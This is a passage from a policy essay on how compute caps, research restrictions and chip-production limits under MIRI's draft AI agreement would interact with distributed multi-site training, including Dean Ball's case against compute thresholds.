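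An agreement also could not withdraw research that is already public. Much of the basic physics was public before governments made nuclear research secret, and DiLoCo has been public since 2023.

Governments could still keep new full-scale results from spreading. In 1940 physicists held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. A developer that had trained a frontier model on a hundred large replicas would know which settings work and which waste months of computing. Few others would have the resources to find out, so withholding that knowledge could delay rivals far more than withholding another way to compress updates.

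Secrecy might not weaken the incentive to do the research, however, because no company could wait for a rival to publish. Each large company might then spend more on its own experiments while the field learned more slowly. Start-ups and universities, which depend on published work, would lose most.

Voluntary restraint seems less likely here than it was at Asilomar, where biologists agreed to guidelines because they feared that their own experiments might be dangerous. Developers of low-communication training mostly regard their work as useful, and for the start-ups it is the whole business. The Soviet experiments also show that a voluntary pause can do little about a government that does not take part. RAND, an American research organisation, finds that no historical model of governance is a perfect analogue for AI.

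### Changing the limits on compute

Governments could also leave the research alone and adjust the limits as methods improve. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster must register if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China, approved it for longer. The draft includes similar powers to change its limits on training runs and the boundaries of restricted research.

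Lowering a site cap is harder than lowering a registration threshold. An owner newly covered by a lower threshold has to declare the cluster, but an owner whose site exceeds a lower cap has to remove chips. At the prices in Epoch's 10-gigawatt design, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has about $1.6 billion of racks and $1 billion of buildings. Halving the cap would force the owner to move $800 million of racks elsewhere and leave about $500 million of buildings empty. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty made countries scrap dozens of large warships, but governments owned those ships. Most American data centres are private, and their owners might claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes.

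Lowering the cap would not necessarily undo the effect of the research. Suppose the penalty for training across sites means that ten sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each do the useful work of 6.4, and a new method removes that penalty. Regulators could restore the old limit on ten sites by cutting the cap to 64,000. But a company could then spread the same million H100-equivalents over 16 sites and train as large a model as it could before the cut. It would also have more sites to link, and so more use for further research.

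Expecting cuts might discourage companies from doing some research, since they would get less lasting benefit from a method that led regulators to lower their caps. It would also discourage them from publishing, because regulators can respond only to methods they know about. Announcing the cuts in advance would be fairer to owners, but it would give companies an early reason to prepare for the stricter caps.

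MIRI's draft also defines large clusters by memory, not only by speed. Chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory between them, the amount on 16 H100s, count as a large cluster however slowly they calculate. Scher and colleagues included this rule to prevent illicit distributed training, since most low-communication methods need room at every site for a full copy of the model. At 12 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes holds a model of about 107 billion parameters. The same rule would hardly matter under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, because each site could have 8 million gigabytes, enough for a model nine times as large as the one in Epoch's design. At small sites, the memory limit would make methods that split a model between sites more useful.

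Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls also consider how fast chips can read their memory, along with the links inside a server. Fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Limits on fast memory would affect what each chip can do at any site, so they would give companies no particular reason to link sites.

A limit on total chips avoids more of these problems. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council cap the world's annual production of AI chips, allowing for replacements and modest growth. If a company could own only 500,000 H100-equivalents, no method of linking sites could give it more. Without a site cap, it could put them all in one place and would not need to link sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for data centres because distributed training will let many data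 centres act as one.

A limit on total chips would provoke different research. Barnett thinks it is plausible that strict compute caps would push researchers toward innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful for smaller systems. DeepSeek's work on efficiency may be an example. Such research would gradually weaken the limit, just as research on linking sites would weaken a per-site cap.

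### The case against compute rules

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, doubts that rules based on compute can last. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he argues that a fixed threshold covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper, while raising it would exempt small models that have become as capable as the old large ones. New ways of building AI can also escape compute thresholds. Ball thought that OpenAI's o1 models, which improve by spending more compute on each answer, probably fell outside SB 1047, even though the bill was meant for the next generation of leading models.

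Ball expects decentralised training, which for him includes multi-site training, to make this worse because nearly everyone in the field would gain from it. Large companies want to combine their scattered sites, universities could pool their few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers need to make the most of limited hardware. He thinks progress is very likely, though he does not know how far it will go. If he is right, a site cap would add little to the existing motives, and a research ban would have to overcome all of them. He also warns that trying to control AI could produce something like the "War on Drugs", with developers working out of sight and governments having less control than before.

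Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not reduce how much they need. The companies with the most chips would also quickly adopt any improvement. This supports limits on total compute more than a per-site cap. The warning about driving work underground applies more to small experiments than to tests with thousands of chips, which are hard to hide.

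The drafters at MIRI agree with Ball that better algorithms will undermine compute limits, so they want to restrict the research as well. Ball would rather have governments build institutions that can cope with advanced AI. The drafters reply that society may be unable to adapt to some of the technologies advanced AI could produce, because attacking with them may take few resources and defending against them may be infeasible. Their case for restricting research depends on that danger. A government that wanted a site cap for more modest reasons would find it much harder to justify the harm to science and free speech.
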